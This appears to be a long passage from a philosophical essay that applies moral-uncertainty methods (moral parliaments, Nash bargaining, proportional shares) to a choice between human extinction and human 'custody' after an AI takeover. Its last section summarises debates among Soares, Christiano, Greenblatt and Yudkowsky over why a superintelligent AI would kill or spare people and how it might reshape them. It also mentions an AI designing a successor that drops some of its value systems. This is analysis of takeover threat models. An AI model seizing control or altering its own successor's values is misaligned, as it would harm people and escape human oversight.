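The policy choice suits a parliament because it already includes a compromise. Let q be the credence in the total view, with the rest in presentism. If talks fail, the total-view delegates vote for prevention and the presentists for survival, so both sides expect a lottery in which prevention has probability q. On a scale from each theory's worst option at 0 to its best at 1, that lottery is worth q to the total-view delegates and 1 − q to the presentists. The mixed option is worth 0.832 and 0.849. Both sides therefore prefer it to the lottery if

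q < 0.832 and 1 − q < 0.849

which holds for any credence in the total view between about 15% and 83%. At equal credence, the total-view delegates expect a gain of 52.4 units from the lottery and 83.9 from the mixed option. The presentists expect 0.043 from the lottery and 0.069 from the mixed option.

Range normalisation gave almost the same thresholds when it used only the options on offer. The two methods differ more when delegates propose new options. At 10% credence in the total view, the presentists value the lottery at 0.90 and reject the mixed option. Suppose someone proposes spending three quarters of the budget on survival and a quarter on the mixed option, which achieves 95% of survival's effect and 20% of prevention's. The presentists value this package at 0.96, and the total-view delegates value it at 0.21, about twice what the lottery is worth to them. Both sides would accept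 the package, but range normalisation would still select survival.

A deal also has to hold until the vote. Suppose all 100 delegates have agreed to support the mixed option, and one total-view delegate switches back to prevention. She thinks she has moved one percentage point of probability from the mixed option to prevention, which gains 0.16 units on the total view. Every other delegate is similarly tempted to switch, and if they all do, the lottery returns.

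One solution is to make promises binding. Heitzig and Simmons (2010) propose another in *Some chance for consensus*. Each voter submits a consensus ballot and a fall-back ballot. If all the consensus ballots name the same option, it wins. Otherwise, a randomly drawn fall-back ballot decides. If every delegate's theory ranks the mixed option above this lottery, no delegate has reason to break the deal, because doing so would only bring back the lottery.

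The drawback is that any single delegate can block an agreement, even one who represents a theory with 1% credence and dislikes every compromise. *Fair group decisions via non-deterministic proportional consensus* (Heitzig, Simmons and Constantino, 2025) describes later methods that give minorities an equal share of power and promote consensus without relying too much on chance.

Newberry and Ord argue that a parliament finds compromises that averaging misses. They plot each option as a point on a graph, with each axis showing one theory's values, and draw a line between the two theories' favourite options. Averaging can never select an option below that line, whatever the credences or the exchange rate, and seldom selects one just above it. They suggest that some versions of the parliament could choose options on either side of the line.

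Their preferred version could not do so in a single vote between two theories, at least if delegates care only about expected value. On the rescaled figures, the two scores add up to 1 at every point on the line between prevention and survival. The lottery is on that line, with scores of q and 1 − q, so any option both sides prefer to it must be above the line. An option worth 0.45 to each side would lose to an even lottery worth 0.5 to each. The mixed option is above the line, with scores that add up to 1.68, so plain averaging can select it too, but only when credence in the total view is between 0.014% and 0.39%. The parliament's advantage is that it selects the mixed option across a much wider range of credences.

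### Custody as a bargaining chip

If the parliament is choosing only between bad custody and extinction, the delegates have no compromise available and nothing to trade. Each votes for the option their theory prefers, and the larger bloc wins, however much the other side has at stake. Extinction therefore ranks higher only if credence in the total view is above 50%, as under My Favourite Theory.

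In *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, a 2014 LessWrong discussion, a contributor objected that a slightly more likely theory wins in the parliament even if it has far less at stake. MacAskill and Ord make the same complaint about My Favourite Theory. The contributor saw no good reason to exclude cases with only one decision, since someone might face a single important decision on their deathbed.

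Stakes begin to matter when the parliament has several questions to settle. In *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, Greaves gives an example in which credence is split evenly between utilitarianism and a common-sense morality. The agent must either kill one person or let two die, and must donate either to reducing existential risk or to the local needy. Killing one and donating to risk reduction is worth 10 on utilitarianism and −10 on common-sense morality. Letting two die and donating to the needy is worth −10 on utilitarianism and 10 on common-sense morality. But letting two die and donating to risk reduction is worth 9 on both theories. The delegates for each theory give way on the question that matters less to their theory, and the result is far better on both theories than an even lottery between their favourite options, which has an expected value of 0.

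Custody could be part of a similar trade. Suppose a regulator's parliament votes on two motions. The first would fund the survival programme, which shifts ten percentage points of probability from extinction to custody, so its stakes are a tenth of those in the outright choice between them. The second would spend a separate budget on prevention rather than on health care worth 0.01 units to people now alive. On presentism, the survival programme gains 0.08 units, and choosing prevention over health care loses 0.004. On the total view, choosing prevention gains about 100 units, or about 125 if later generations in bad custody are as large as today's, because a takeover is then much worse.

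The obvious deal is that the total-view delegates support the survival programme and the presentists support prevention in return. Whether the total-view delegates would agree depends on what custody is like.

| Later lives in custody | Value of the survival programme on the total view | When total-view delegates would make the deal |
|---|---|---|
| Good | +5.08 | Never; they support the programme anyway |
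| Bad | −4.92 | Credence in the total view below 95% |
| Bad, with generations as large as today's | −500 | Credence in the total view below 20% |

Custody is a concession only when it is bad, and the concession grows with the number of people in its later generations. With the population of the worked case, cutting the chance of a takeover by 0.05 percentage points would make up for it. At equal credence, both sides expect twice as much from the deal as from leaving the two motions to lotteries.

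In the last row, the total-view delegates lose 500 units from the survival programme, four times the 125 they gain from prevention. With few seats, they would still make the deal because they would otherwise expect to lose both votes. With more seats, they would rather refuse the deal and risk the votes.

If credence in the total view is below about 5%, the presentists are too confident of winning both votes to give up the whole health budget, but they might give up part of it. If effects are proportional to spending, the two total-view delegates in a chamber of 100 could get up to about 40% of that budget spent on prevention in return for supporting the survival programme. Bostrom gives a similar example, in which someone with 10% credence in total utilitarianism and 90% in egoism might donate some of their income to research on existential risk and otherwise live selfishly.

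It is odd that the two delegates get anything, since they could not have won either vote under the actual count. The regulator would take money from health care to remove a risk that exists only in the delegates' minds. A defender could reply that a theory with 2% credence deserves some influence, and that the false belief is just a way of providing it. That is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why the right amount of influence is whatever the majority would concede because of a false belief.

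### Agendas, threats and claimed stakes

The deal also depends on the parliament considering both motions together. Suppose credence in the total view is 40% and custody is bad. If the motions come up separately and neither side expects the second when voting on the first, the presentist majority wins both, so the regulator funds the survival programme and health care. If they come up together, the regulator still funds the survival programme but funds prevention instead of health care. Whoever schedules the motions therefore decides whether prevention gets any money.

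Bostrom acknowledged that he and Ord had no rule for setting the agenda. Newberry and Ord suggest using common sense, and convening the parliament when the moral stakes are more than trivial and the options fairly clear. They recognise that separate decisions can add up to a sequence that every theory ranks below another available sequence. A single decision covering a whole lifetime would avoid this, but nobody could work out what the parliament would choose.

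Separate votes can also produce circular rankings, as happened with Ursula under My Favourite Option. Newberry and Ord call this a major theoretical defect, but they also think a rule can hardly avoid both this defect and fanaticism, because any rule that is neither reckless nor timid must produce circular rankings.

Some motions could change the parliament itself. A contributor to *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* describes a problem that two workshops had failed to solve. An AI that decides by a vote among several value systems is designing its successor, and one proposal would leave some of those systems out. The delegates who would keep their seats have strong reason to vote for it. A presentist majority could likewise bind a regulator never to consider future generations. Another contributor replied that delegates who didn't know which motions were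 coming would have reason to agree in advance to oppose all such proposals, but expected some to refuse if they saw a chance to exclude their opponents first.

Bostrom also wanted to rule out blackmail, but had no full account of what counts as it. The two motions show why this is difficult. If custody is good, the total-view delegates want the survival programme to pass, but they could threaten to vote against it unless the presentists supported prevention. At equal credence, the presentists would lose 0.04 units if the delegates carried out the threat and only 0.002 if they gave in, so they would probably give in. The votes cast would then be the same as in the honest deal over bad custody.

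A rule against threats would therefore have to take into account how the delegates would have voted without negotiation. This is easy to establish for two theories and two motions, since their values are known. It is much harder in a long negotiation, where refusing one deal in the hope of a better one is ordinary bargaining. *Metanormative Methods*, a guide from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, also leaves open whether to allow extortion and how to prohibit it formally.

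To use the parliament, a decision-maker has to guess how its delegates would bargain. Newberry and Ord accept that fully specifying the model might be about as hard as working out the ideal form of government. One contributor to the LessWrong discussion suggested replacing the delegates' ingenuity with a fixed algorithm, which is roughly what Nash bargaining does.

The parliament does limit how much influence a theory can gain by assigning enormous stakes. Multiplying every value on the total view by a thousand would change nothing, because its delegates would have the same number of votes and rank every deal in the same order. Making flourishing last ten times as long would change their priorities, and they would concede bad custody at any credence up to 99.5%, rather than 95%. But they would have nothing more to offer the presentists, who would be no more willing to deal than before.

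A theory can also gain influence by giving little weight to most issues. In a chamber of 100 delegates with 100 motions to decide, a delegate who cares about only one motion can offer each of her 99 colleagues her vote on a different motion in return for their vote on hers. If every colleague cares slightly more about the motion offered than about hers, they will all accept, and a theory with 1% credence will decide the issue. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe bargaining as only "somewhat less prone" to fanaticism than expected choiceworthiness, which seems fair for a parliament that allows this much trading.

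### The Moral Parliament Tool

The choice of procedure makes a large difference in practice. Rethink Priorities' *Moral Parliament Tool*, released in 2024, lets users fill a parliament with delegates for different worldviews and divide a budget among 19 hypothetical charitable projects. Each worldview combines a moral theory with an attitude to risk. The tool scores each project on each worldview, then applies the decision rule the user selects. Voting and bargaining are separate rules, so the tool doesn't simulate Bostrom's negotiation followed by a vote.

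One project, the Cassandra Fund, raises public awareness of existential threats to get safety laws passed. In a parliament that represents every worldview equally, the project does poorly at first under expected choiceworthiness, Nash bargaining and approval voting. If a user makes the benefits of success ten times as large, expected choiceworthiness and Nash bargaining both favour it, but approval voting still doesn't. The person-affecting worldview's assessment of such projects doesn't change, however valuable the future becomes.

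Rethink Priorities also modelled the effective altruism community, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible. Using a 2019 survey as a rough guide, they gave two thirds of the seats to utilitarians of various kinds. The parliament chose among nine projects, three each in global health, animal welfare and global catastrophic risk. The three risk projects were the Cassandra Fund, a pandemic project and an AI project.

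| Rule | Where the money goes |
|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | Mostly catastrophic risk |
| Expected choiceworthiness | AI and shrimp welfare |
| Ranked-choice voting | Shrimp welfare alone |
| Approval voting | A mix of all three areas |
| Nash bargaining | The widest mix, along with a rule that lets each worldview spend its own share |

The same delegates and projects can thus lead to anything from a single shrimp charity to a broad portfolio, depending on the rule. These results are better evidence about the rules than about the causes, because the projects are invented and the tool's designers found it hard to agree on the numbers. Part of the spread comes from assuming that each extra dollar given to a project does less good than the last, though the designers report the same general pattern without that assumption.

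In the tool's version of approval voting, a delegate approves any option that provides at least 80% of the value of her ideal one. In the worked case, with value measured as gain over doing nothing, the mixed option provides 84% on the total view and 86% on presentism, so every delegate approves it. No delegate approves both prevention and survival, so the mixed option wins however credence is divided between the two theories, even at 1% or 99%, where the lottery-based parliament would have rejected it.

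But users can change the 80% threshold. At 85%, the total-view delegates no longer approve the mixed option. Prevention then wins if the total-view delegates have a majority, and the mixed option ties with survival if the presentists do.

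## Nash bargaining and shares of resources, since 2019

In a paper circulated as a draft in 2019 and published in 2024, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt replaced the moral parliament's imagined negotiations with a formula from bargaining theory, the economic study of how people share the gains from cooperating. Other philosophers have since proposed bargaining that starts by giving each theory a share of the decision-maker's money and time. None of these philosophers discusses custody, so the verdicts below are new calculations from the illustrative worked case.

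### The product of the gains

In this model each moral theory is a player, and its preferences are the theory's ranking of the options. The model also needs a disagreement point, which is the outcome if the players fail to agree. No player accepts an outcome that its theory ranks below that point. Among the acceptable outcomes, the method selects the one with the highest product of gains, with each gain raised to the power of the decision-maker's credence in the theory. For someone with credence q in the total view and the rest in presentism, the score of option A is

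N(A) = G₁(A)^q × G₂(A)^(1 − q)

where G₁(A) is how much better A is than the disagreement point on the total view, and G₂(A) is how much better it is on presentism. Economists know the outcome with the highest score as the Nash bargaining solution, after the mathematician John Nash. An option that gives either player no gain scores zero, which is why the method leans towards compromise.

The formula needs no rate of exchange between theories. Multiplying every value on the total view by 1,000 would multiply every option's score by 1,000^q, so the ranking would stay the same. Adding a constant to all of a theory's values also leaves the ranking unchanged, because the constant cancels out of the gains. The formula also gives the same answer however one divides up theories. Presentism with 20% credence and necessitarianism with 30% contribute G^0.2 × G^0.3 = G^0.5 to each of the three policies'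 scores, as a single theory with 50% would.

The disagreement point is harder to settle. When a union and an employer fail to agree, it is a strike, but moral theories don't really negotiate, so there is no fact about what would happen if they failed to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest several candidates without committing to one. The disagreement point could give each theory the value it assigns to the available option it ranks worst. It could be a lottery in which each theory's chance of dictating the choice equals the decision-maker's credence in it. It could also be whatever happens if the decision-maker does nothing.

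### Verdicts on the three policies

Suppose first that a regulator has only two options, prevention and survival, but may also choose between them by lottery or divide the budget. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove that with two options, and each theory's worst option as the disagreement point, the Nash bargaining solution is a lottery weighted by credence. With each theory's worst option at 0 and its best at 1, a chance s of prevention is worth s on the total view and 1 − s on presentism. If q is the credence in the total view, the score is therefore s^q × (1 − s)^(1 − q), which is highest when s equals q. At 30% credence in the total view, a 30% chance of prevention scores 0.543, a 50% chance scores 0.500, and a 10% chance scores 0.466.

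If effects are proportional to spending, allocating 30% of the budget to prevention and 70% to survival has the same expected value as the lottery under each theory. The regulator could therefore split the budget in proportion to its credence in each theory.

Restoring the mixed option changes the result. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, each of two theories assigns 1 to its own favourite, 0 to the other's, and 0.7 to a third option, which wins for any credence between 30% and 70%. In this case, the mixed option is worth more than 0.8 on both theories, so it wins outright over a wider range, from about 15% to 83%. The parliament's delegates would accept it over the same range. Outside that range, the formula selects a combination. At 90% credence in the total view, for instance, 60% of the money goes to the mixed option and 40% to prevention.

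The disagreement point affects these figures to varying degrees:

| If talks fail | Only prevention and survival available | Mixed option wins outright |
|---|---|---|
| Each theory gets its worst option | Split by credence | 15% to 83% |
| The regulator does nothing | All to survival below 5%, all to prevention above 93% | 15% to 83% |
| A lottery weighted by credence decides | Split by credence | 33% to 65% |

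All percentages are credences in the total view. If the alternative is doing nothing, each player gains a little even from the other's favourite policy, so a small enough minority can end up with no money of its own. The lottery narrows the range for the mixed option because a theory with high credence already expects to do well without a deal.

A bad option can still distort the result, as it can under range normalisation. Suppose the list again includes the all-out race to build more capable AI, which both theories rank last. If the disagreement point is set at the value each theory gives its worst option on the whole list, the race lowers that point for both, and at equal credence survival overtakes the mixed option. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt would exclude any option that is worse than some other option on every theory before finding each theory's worst. This removes the race, so the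 mixed option wins again. They add that averaging could use the same remedy, by matching the spread of theories' values across only the remaining options.

### A lottery over extinction

The formula is much harder to accept in the outright choice between bad custody and extinction, with the worst-case disagreement point. Under the formula, a regulator should choose extinction with a probability equal to their credence in the total view, whether that is 30% or 2%. The size of the stakes makes no difference as long as the two theories disagree, so the probability would be the same if the later generations' misery were a hundred times greater or half as great.

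Few people would let a weighted lottery decide whether everyone dies. A defender could reply that every decision rule has some unwelcome results, and that averaging would choose extinction outright at both of these credences. The lottery puts people now alive at less risk than averaging does.

An objection from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt is more damaging. In their example, a donor named James is torn between a theory that favours fighting poverty and one that favours animal welfare. Many people in his position want to divide the money. The bargaining formula can recommend this, but it rates tossing a weighted coin and giving the whole sum to one cause as equally good. People who want to divide the money generally don't think the coin toss is as good, so the formula doesn't explain why compromise appeals to them.

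Nash bargaining maximises the product of gains, which is the same as maximising the average logarithm of the gains, weighted by credence. This penalises options that do well on one theory and badly on another, but not options that are a gamble on every theory. Suppose that, on both theories, one policy is certain to bring a modest gain, while another will bring either a catastrophe or an enormous gain. If their expected gains are equal on each theory, the formula ranks the two policies equally.

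One could defend the coin on the grounds that if thousands of donors in James's position each tossed it, their total donations would divide in about the right proportions. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think this confuses moral uncertainty with the separate problem of coordinating donors. The defence also doesn't apply to extinction, because humanity can go extinct only once.

Even with lotteries ruled out, the Nash formula can't rank custody against extinction. With the worst-case disagreement point, custody gives the total view no gain and extinction gives presentism none, so both score zero. A real compromise would be a custody in which people now alive lived out their lives and nobody else was born. If the lack of children didn't make those lives worse, this would be worth 0.8 on both theories, and neither would rank bad custody or extinction above it. But a decision-maker couldn't count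 on arranging it, since people in custody have no control over their collective future.

The lottery is therefore a strong reason not to use the formula directly for a single, irreversible choice between two outcomes. It is a much weaker objection to bargaining over policy, where money can be divided and the mixed option is a compromise that both theories rate highly.

### How a theory with low credence can still win

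Bargaining resists fanaticism better than averaging does, because inflating a theory's values gives it no extra influence. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that the resistance has limits. With two options, a theory with very low credence can still get its way if the disagreement point leaves the other theory in a weak enough position. Let p₁ be the credence in the likelier theory, which favours option A, and p₂ the credence in the less likely one, which favours B. The formula selects B outright if

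p₂ ÷ p₁ > [(A − B) ÷ (B − d)]₁ × [(B − d) ÷ (B − A)]₂

where d is the disagreement point and the small numbers show which theory supplies the values. Whether real cases meet this condition is unclear to them, because it depends on how one chooses d.

The condition is easy to meet in the outright choice. For example, suppose the regulator has 2% credence in the total view and custody would be bad.

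| If talks fail | The formula's verdict |
|---|---|
| Each theory gets its worst option | 98% chance of custody, 2% of extinction |
| Bad custody happens | Custody |
| Extinction happens | Extinction |
| A more painful extinction happens | Extinction |

The two middle verdicts don't depend on the regulator's credences, as long as it has some credence in each theory. If extinction is the default, the total-view player refuses any chance of bad custody, so even a one-in-a-million credence in the total view prevents a deal. If custody is the default, the presentist player likewise refuses any chance of extinction, however small the credence in presentism.

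In the last row, the dying suffer more if bargaining fails than they would under the extinction option, and both theories count the extra suffering equally. The formula then selects extinction once credence in the total view passes 1.6%, the same threshold as under plain averaging. The suffering serves as a common unit, so the disagreement point reintroduces the exchange rate between theories that the method was supposed to avoid.

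Vetoes can also block policies. If custody would be bad and the alternative to agreement is doing nothing, any credence in the total view vetoes a proposal to fund survival alone, which is worth −4.92 on that view. A deal becomes possible when the budget can also fund prevention. At 2% credence in the total view, about 7% of the budget would go to prevention and the rest to survival. Prevention would get 2% if the budget were split by credence, and the whole budget under averaging.

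### Giving each theory a share of the budget

In *Wheeling and dealing*, Plant (2022) presents a less technical version, which he calls internal bargaining. The decision-maker imagines dividing into sub-agents, each certain of one moral theory. Each sub-agent gets a share of the decision-maker's money and time equal to the decision-maker's credence in that theory. Sub-agents may spend their shares as they like or make deals with each other.

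One of Plant's examples is close to the policy choice. Someone has 60% credence in total utilitarianism, which prioritizes reducing existential risks such as those from unsafe AI, and 40% in a person-affecting view that prioritizes helping people in poverty. Averaging would give all the money to risk reduction, even at 1% credence in total utilitarianism. Under internal bargaining, neither sub-agent has anything to offer the other, so 60% of the money goes to risk reduction and 40% to poverty.

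Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, call this principle Proportionality and think many people already regard it as common sense. They point out that the philanthropists Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna have promised to give away billions of dollars in a way that appears to follow it. Averaging recommends such a split only by coincidence, for instance if the benefits of funding each cause diminish at exactly the right rate.

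Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's formula can also depart from shares proportional to credence. Lloyd, in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, gives the example of a donor with 60% credence in a theory that favours global health and 40% in one that favours future generations. Suppose the health theory is averse to risk, preferring a certain donation to a gamble with the same average, and a lottery will award the whole budget to one theory if bargaining fails. The health theory will then accept only half the money to avoid the risk of getting nothing. Lloyd sees no reason why a theory's attitude to risk should reduce its share. Under the property rights approach, each theory owns its share from the start and can always spend it as it wishes.

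A rigid split can also waste money. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine a donor, Jane, divided equally between total utilitarianism and anti-natalism, the view that it is wrong to create people even if they would be happy. Half her money would fund fertility treatment and half contraception, and the effects would cancel out. Malaria nets have some value on both theories. In the example, giving everything to nets is worth 3 on each theory and splitting the money is worth 0, so the two sides sign a contract to buy nets.

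Something similar could happen over custody. Suppose custody would be bad and later generations living under it would be as large as today's. A total-view sub-agent would then prefer to spend money on making takeovers less survivable rather than on preventing them, while a presentist sub-agent would spend it on making them more survivable. At equal credence, these efforts would cancel out. Prevention is worth about 125 units on the total view and 0.006 on presentism, so both sub-agents would do better by agreeing to spend most of the budget on it.

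With good custody and the original three policies, the contract would usually include the mixed option. Kaczmarek and colleagues use the proportional split as the disagreement point and Nash's original formula, which multiplies the gains without raising them to any power. The mixed option then gets the whole budget if credence in the total view is between about 26% and 72%. At 10% credence in that view, 39% of the money goes to the mixed option and 61% to survival. Both sides prefer this to spending 10% on prevention and 90% on survival.

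Lloyd reaches the same division with a different rule. For each player, the rule finds the fraction of acceptable deals that the player ranks no higher than the proposed one, and it picks the deal that makes the lowest of these fractions as high as possible. Because the rule uses only the order in which players rank deals, it can include moral theories that don't obey expected utility theory, which the Nash formula can't.

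Leaving out the powers makes the result depend on how theories are counted, though Kaczmarek and colleagues consider the difference unimportant for their purposes. At 30% credence in the total view, the mixed option gets the whole budget as long as presentism counts as one theory. If the other 70% is divided equally between presentism and necessitarianism, the bargain includes three theories, two of which favor the same outcome. About 10% of the budget then moves to survival, although nobody's moral opinions have changed.

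### When nobody can divide the choice

Proportionality gives no guidance when the options are discrete, as Kaczmarek and colleagues admit. In their example, a trolley is about to kill two strangers, and the only way to stop it is to push a man called George in front of it. The person deciding has 10% credence in a theory that requires the push and 90% in one that forbids it. They cannot carry out 10% of the push, and even dangling George's legs over the track would violate his rights completely.

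They offer two ways to extend their theory. Both give each moral theory lottery tickets in proportion to its credence and let the theories make contracts before the draw. In the first, the decision-maker holds the lottery, so George has a 10% chance of being pushed. One of the three authors finds this plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive". In the second, the decision-maker skips the draw and takes whichever option was most likely to win, which saves George. Lloyd's own paper also gives each theory a fair chance of winning a lottery.

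Contracts distinguish the second proposal from My Favourite Option. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe a flooded mine with ten giraffes in one shaft and twenty canaries in the other. Blocking either shaft saves the animals in it and drowns the rest, while blocking neither saves six giraffes and twelve canaries. The decision-maker is divided equally between a view that counts all the animals equally and one that counts a canary as a quarter of a giraffe. Blocking neither shaft saves the equivalent of 18 giraffes on the first view and 9 on the second. Tossing a coin to decide which shaft to block saves an average of 15 on the first view and 7.5 on the second, so both sides agree in advance to block neither.

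A regulator who had to adopt one of the three policies in full would choose the mixed option for the same reason, at any credence in the total view between about 15% and 83%. Survival is the policy most likely to win the draw below that range, and prevention is the most likely above it.

A choice between bad custody and extinction leaves nothing to put in a contract. If the lottery is held, a regulator with 30% credence in the total view again faces a 30% chance of extinction. Without the lottery, the regulator chooses extinction if that credence is above one half and custody otherwise. My Favourite Theory gives the same answer and likewise ignores the stakes.

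Plant prefers bargains that extend over time, in which a sub-agent that cares little about one decision gives way in return for something later. The sub-agent representing the more credible theory could impose its choice, but Plant expects this to be rare because the other sub-agent would then refuse to cooperate when its help was needed.

The argument requires a later decision that matters to both sides. Extinction would leave no such decision, and although people would survive under custody, they would have no control over the future that the total-view sub-agent wants to protect. Any bargain over custody would therefore have to include something decided before the takeover, as when the parliament's delegates traded support for survival against support for prevention. If the outright choice were the last one, the more credible theory's sub-agent would have no reason to compromise.

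### One decision or several

Whether bargaining leads to a trade often depends on how the decision-maker groups choices. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show this with Greaves's example about a killing and a donation. If the theories bargain over both questions together, they reach the same compromise as the parliament's delegates, but if the questions come up separately, the decision-maker has to toss a fair coin for each and can lose the compromise.

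They call this the problem of small worlds. In principle, the decision-maker should consider a complete plan for life, but nobody can do that, and any smaller group of decisions seems arbitrary. Averaging avoids the problem as long as every theory agrees that the issues are separate.

The problem becomes severe when a lottery can have an irreversible result. Suppose the regulator with 30% credence in the total view had to choose between bad custody and extinction every year for ten years. Treating the ten choices as one decision gives a 30% chance of extinction, while treating them as separate decisions raises it to about 97%.

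Kaczmarek and colleagues answer that the grouping need not be arbitrary, because the options should be the plans a person can decide on now. Almost anyone can settle a donation and a life-or-death choice together, so those belong in one bargain, whereas nobody can settle the rest of their life. This works well for individuals, but a legislature that can't bind its successors can only decide this year's answer, so the rule would require the yearly lottery.

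Lloyd would let theories make contracts about future decisions. In one case, a decision-maker receives 100 units of money now and 100 later, and two equally credible theories each care much more about a different date. Splitting each sum equally between the theories is worth 750 according to each. If each theory trades its share at the date it cares less about for the other's share at the date it cares more about, the result is worth 1,100 according to each.

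When new evidence upsets such a contract, Lloyd argues that the decision-maker should follow the deal the theories would have made with that evidence. Suppose the total-view side had agreed to fund survival because it expected custody to be good, and researchers then found that custody would probably be bad. The old terms would no longer apply, and the total-view side could demand more prevention in return.

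### Bargaining or averaging

In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining was inferior to at least one version of averaging, in which theories are given an equal spread of values. Neither method needs a natural rate of exchange, and both are somewhat sensitive to stakes. They favoured averaging because it avoids the problem of small worlds and treats moral and factual risk alike. They thought the best argument for bargaining was its resistance to fanaticism. But in the abstract of the published version, they describe which of the two is superior as "an open question".

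Kaczmarek and colleagues question whether moral and factual uncertainty should be treated alike. Gamblers can measure every outcome in dollars, but rival moral theories may have no common measure. They also think a good response to moral uncertainty is a good compromise, whereas expected utility theory is designed to find good gambles. The first point has little force for the total view and presentism, which share an obvious unit. The second is more persuasive in the policy choice, where the mixed option keeps most of the value at stake according to both theories, but it doesn't help when the only options are bad custody and extinction.

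Plant supports the distinction with a pair of cases. In the first, a person can save one life for certain or take a one-in-a-million chance of saving a billion. In the second, the alternative to saving a life is converting someone to a religion that has a one-in-a-million chance of being true, and according to which a conversion is worth a billion lives. He thinks choosing the conversion is a mistake, but taking the chance in the first case is not. If that is right, fanaticism about theories is worse than fanaticism about outcomes. The intuition is weaker when the credence is 2%, and someone who shares it might still want the total view to have more than 2% of the budget.

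Plant acknowledges that internal bargaining also has trouble explaining why anyone should study ethics. Each sub-agent is already certain of its theory, so research can only change how much money it controls. A regulator that was 98% sure of presentism might learn a great deal from an inquiry into whether future generations count, but its presentist sub-agent would see the inquiry only as a threat to its share and would vote to spend the money on something else.

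## What the debate about AI takeover adds, since 2023

The worked case assumes that half of all takeovers kill everyone, that people who survive one live no longer than people do now, and that AI minds fare no better after a takeover than without one. Writers on AI risk have disputed all three assumptions since 2023. No takeover has happened, so their figures are personal judgements. Some of these judgements make little difference to the policy choice, while others reverse what presentism or the total view recommends. The verdicts on the three policies are again new calculations from the worked case.

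### The price of sparing people

In April 2023 Nate Soares, who later wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, posted *But why would the AI kill us?*. He argued that a superintelligent AI that was indifferent to people would still kill them. It could burn the biosphere for energy, or enclose the Sun to capture its light, which would freeze the Earth. It would also have a reason to kill people because they might build a rival AI.

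The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied that Soares should have put numbers on this. He guessed that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. Sparing people would mainly delay the AI, because it would have to keep the Earth habitable during rapid industrial growth, and he thought the delay was closer to a month than a year. With so little to gain from killing people, an AI might spare them out of even a very faint preference for human survival. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on preserving the environment, or on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

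Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at around 50%. AI systems fighting one another might seize whatever people need to live, and a weak AI might kill people because it had no other way to control them. An AI might also dislike people, or want the Earth for something else.

Soares agreed that an AI might well care a little about something resembling humans, but he would not count it as survival if the AI replaced people with an improved imitation. He also did not rule out a small human future in an alien zoo or on an asteroid converted into a computer. He thought such a future mattered little compared with who gets the rest of the universe, which is close to the total view's judgement of custody. Another participant objected that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls the universe. That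 objection is closer to presentism, so the disagreement was partly about values.

Ryan Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research divide the question into parts. He thinks an AI is perhaps 85% likely to have at least a small motive to keep people alive, either because it cares or because someone it trades with does. He gives a 20% chance that a small motive would not be enough, for instance because rival AIs were racing to expand. That leaves about a 70% chance that the motive exists and works. After allowing for stronger motives and for AIs that don't want to expand quickly, he puts extinction from industrial growth at 15%. Adding AIs that want people dead, and killing during the takeover itself, brings the total to about 25%. In the other 75% of cases he expects 35% of people to die, so the expected share of deaths is

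0.25 + (0.75 × 0.35) = 0.51

Greenblatt describes these as low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. His first input is an 85% chance that an AI would care at least a little, but one reader who accepted the outline of his argument put that chance at no more than 10–15%.

The policy choice depends surprisingly little on these estimates. With Greenblatt's figures, a quarter of takeovers end in extinction and custody is worth 0.65 units to people now alive. Maximising expected choiceworthiness then ranks prevention first when credence in the total view exceeds 0.32%, compared with 0.39% in the original case. If 90% of takeovers killed everyone and custody kept its original value, the threshold would again be 0.39%. Greenblatt doubts that moving the probability of extinction from 10% to 90% should change anyone's actions much. On these numbers he is right, at least about a choice between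 policies of fixed size.

Since keeping people alive would take few resources, people in custody might also get very few. Suppose they had a billionth of the resources that a free humanity would have used, and that the same resources supported the same amount of well-being in either case. On the total view, custody would then be worth a billionth of flourishing, instead of the 0.5% in the worked case, and prevention would gain about a hundred million times as much as survival.

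### Caring a little, in the wrong way

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an AI could end up with slightly human preferences. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, they argue that this need not produce lives that people would want. An AI might have millions of preferences, one of them for "free people getting what they want", and spend a billionth of the universe on it. But its other preferences would affect how it satisfied that one. People who value nature might still edit out the parasites that eat animals alive, and an AI that wanted to preserve humans might edit humans too.

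Even an undistorted preference for giving people what they want can go badly. An AI might grant every wish within an energy budget until someone wished for humanity's destruction. It might satisfy people's desire for revenge as readily as their desire for love, or hold them to the moral standards of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. It might store human minds on a computer and leave them alone, and the first person to master the system could become a permanent dictator. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as examples, not predictions, because they don't expect an AI to spare people.

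The list of bad forms of custody is a good answer to anyone who infers that custody would be pleasant because keeping humans alive would take few resources. It doesn't show how likely bad custody is, because one could write an equally long list of tolerable forms. Yet the total view's ranking of custody and extinction depends on that probability, and neither side of the debate estimates it.

Some of the dispute is about what counts as staying alive. Redwood Research counts someone as dead if an AI turns them into an extremely different person without their informed consent. Soares's improved imitations would probably meet this definition. On the total view, only well-being matters, so custody would be good if the AI edited people into contentment and their descendants were equally content. On presentism, the answer depends on whether the edited people are still the people who were alive when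 the choice was made. If they aren't, nobody who matters on presentism has survived, and this kind of custody ranks level with extinction. The total view would then give more reason than presentism to make sacrifices for survival.

### Surgery or Russian roulette

The original case also leaves out what superintelligence might do for people now alive, which is the subject of Bostrom's 2026 paper. In its simplest model, 40 remaining years of life become 1,400, which is why an immediate launch is worth a risk of up to 97% for existing people. The general condition is

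x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) ÷ (q₁ × m₀)

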